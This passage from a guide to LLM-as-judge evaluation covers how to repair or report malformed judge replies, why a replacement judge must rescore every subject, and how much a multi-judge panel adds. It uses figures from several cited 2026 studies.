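A looser parser is the cheapest repair to try because it needs no new calls to the judge, but it often recovers fewer replies than expected. Verma removed the code fence from 681 failed replies, and 48.0% then met the requirements. The figure was 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so how well this repair works can depend heavily on the model.

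Some evaluators choose not to loosen the parser at all. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if formal mathematics matches its intended meaning. In its simplest setting, a reply counts only if it consists solely of the word "aligned" or "misaligned". The software never repairs a reply or infers a label from an explanation, and it includes failures in the denominator when it calculates accuracy. This rule suits a test of the judges themselves, because replying as instructed is part of their job, but it discards usable verdicts when the judge is only a tool for scoring other models.

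*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes the more tolerant approach. Its parser removes code fences and extracts the first JSON object. If that fails, it searches the text for a permitted label, and if it finds none, it records "unknown", which counts as a failure. The parser never recorded "unknown" in 72,620 judged outputs.

Searching free text for a label is the riskiest of those steps. One benchmark in the cybersecurity audit treated the first answer letter in a model's explanation as its choice, even if the model was explaining why that option was wrong. Before adopting a looser parser, the team should check that it returns the same verdict as the old parser wherever both find one, and read a sample of the verdicts that only the new parser finds.

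A second model can find answers that no fixed rule would, as it did for most of the tumour measurements that MedVision's parser had rejected from Llama-3.2-11B. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* shows that recovering answers can lower a score as well as raise it. On the English questions, a fixed rule could read 97 of Qwen3-1.7B's 137 answers, and 52 of those were correct (53.6%). Leaving out the other 40 overstated the model's accuracy, because a second model judged only 15 of them correct, which lowered the overall figure to 48.9%.

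That benchmark gives the second model the correct letter, which could lead it to credit a subject that mentioned the right option without choosing it. Withholding the correct answer, as MedVision does, is safer. Similarly, a second model that reads a judge's reply should not see the subject's answer, or it may start judging that answer itself.

### A judge that almost never broke the format

The judge in the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4, needed hardly any of these repairs. It graded ten models' answers to 48,662 questions, which took 486,620 calls. The prompt required it to return only a JSON object containing the subject's answer, a verdict and a one-sentence justification. GPT-5.4 complied in 100.0% of the 414,520 multiple-choice calls and 99.99% of the other 72,100, and every verdict the parser read was one of the two permitted words.

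Many of the subjects formatted their answers far less reliably than the judge did. Primus-Merged, for example, scored 0.3% on a benchmark when its answers had to match exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The judge's replies were still readable, so a capable judge with a short, fixed format can return readable verdicts almost every time, even when the answers it scores are badly formatted. However, the result covers only one judge, and the researchers had turned off the provider's content filters for the hosted models they tested, so it may not show how often a filter would block a judge on such material.

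It also doesn't show whether the judge is accurate, so the researchers checked that separately. People agreed with the judge on all 80 decisions in a random sample, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. In a sample of 120 difficult cases, the judge was right on 113 (94.2%), even though its formatting was near-perfect. Its mistakes included giving credit for an answer that the subject had never settled on. Two others occurred because the instructions told it to expect a letter for a true-or-false question, and the researchers corrected this kind of error before calculating scores.

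A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded 437,508 of the answers and agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts. These questions had known answers, so both judges mainly compared the subject's answers with a reference. Judges can differ much more when they assess quality.

### A new judge must rescore everyone

When only one subject's answers fail, sending just those answers to another judge and keeping the existing scores for the rest could skew the comparison between subjects. For example, in Mittal and colleagues' study, two judges read the same answers to 800 workplace dilemmas and decided whether each answer complied with every relevant value. The table shows the compliance rates before the researchers tried to improve them.

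| Subject | Qwen2.5-32B as judge | Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 44.8% | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 46.6% | 17.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 44.4% | 17.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini score within a point of each other under either judge. If the second judge had scored only Phi, the table would have shown 60.8% against 44.4%, a 16.4-point gap caused by the change of judge.

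The two judges gave the same label in 87.6% of individual decisions. The difference was still large because each dilemma involved about four values and an answer had to comply with all of them, so one changed label was enough to turn a pass into a fail.

A stricter judge isn't necessarily a better one. On a small sample, the first judge agreed with two human labellers at kappas of 0.40 and 0.43, and the second at only 0.27 and 0.30. The labellers agreed with each other at just 0.25, so their labels were not a firm standard for either judge. The comparisons between methods were more robust than the compliance rates. In all nine comparisons that the researchers repeated with the second judge, the method that had done better under the first judge did better again.

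*User as Code* (Li, 2026) compared seven systems that answer questions about a user's past conversations. Gemini 3 Flash had both written and judged all 7,700 answers, so Li had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rescore every answer to check the scores.

| | LOCOMO benchmark | LongMemEval benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per system | 600 | 500 |
| Same verdict from both judges | 90.0% to 93.0% | 95.6% to 99.2% |
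| Kappa | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Fall in score under Claude | 2.3 to 6.0 points | 0.0 to 1.6 points |
| Ranking of the seven systems | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Even with agreement this high, replacing the judge for only some systems could have changed the ranking. On LOCOMO, a system that read the entire conversation history scored 79.8% under Gemini and 77.5% under Claude. Li's system came second under both judges, with 78.8% and 75.7%. If Claude had rescored only the full-history system, Li's would have moved into first place.

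Li's check is good evidence that the rankings didn't depend on which of these two judges scored the answers. It is weaker evidence about whether the judges are compatible with other subjects, because the same model wrote every answer. The judges could also have agreed with each other and both been wrong.

Two judges that agree on one criterion may disagree on another. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), a Qwen judge rescored material that a Gemini judge had already scored from 0 to 1 on each of two criteria. The average score for correct use of software tools barely changed, but the average for the coherence of the conversation shifted by about 0.16, and the judges disagreed about which set of conversations was the least coherent. Any check of a replacement judge should therefore cover every criterion the evaluation reports.

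### Would a panel be safer?

Some evaluators use several judges and take the majority verdict, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

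$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On the first dataset $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independence.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
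| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires labelled answers. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. A team with no labels may reasonably prefer a panel, but one that has labelled enough answers to validate a judge will usually do as well or better with that judge alone, at a fraction of the cost.

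Missing scores can also make a panel treat subjects unequally. Suppose the most lenient of three judges can't score most of subject B's answers. Only the two stricter judges then score those answers, while all three score every other subject's, which amounts to a partial replacement. Kohli gave each unreadable verdict a random label, which did little harm because there were only 28. If a judge validly scored 9% of B's answers, the same rule would make 91% of its votes on B random.

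A panel is more useful for deciding which answers people should check. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they were split. People could check the split decisions first, although this would miss the mistakes that all nine judges shared.

### Repair, report or drop the comparison

Repair is worth trying if the logs point to a cause and the team can apply the remedy to every subject. The team can also work out in advance how much the repair has to achieve. In the constructed case, subject A's worst-case upper bound was 0.709, and subject B's 18 valid scores averaged 0.80. If B's average stayed at 0.80, B would rank first whatever its missing scores were once its valid-rate passed

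$$\frac{0.709}{0.80} \approx 89\%$$

Repairing the parser alone would raise B's valid-rate only to 45%. Perfectly repairing both the judge's step and the parser would raise it to 90%, which is just enough before allowing for sampling error. If the team doesn't expect to reach 90%, it would do better to spend the money on human grades for a random sample of B's unscored answers.

If the repairs don't work well enough and there is no budget for human grading, the team can report B as unscored, with its valid-rate and the reasons for the failures. This is enough when the evaluation's main claims concern other subjects. The next team will also know that this judge and subject don't work together under these settings.

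If the main claim compares B with another subject, the team should drop that claim when the worst-case ranges still overlap and nothing else is known about the missing scores. B should still stay in the results table, because without its row readers can't tell that the evaluation included it.
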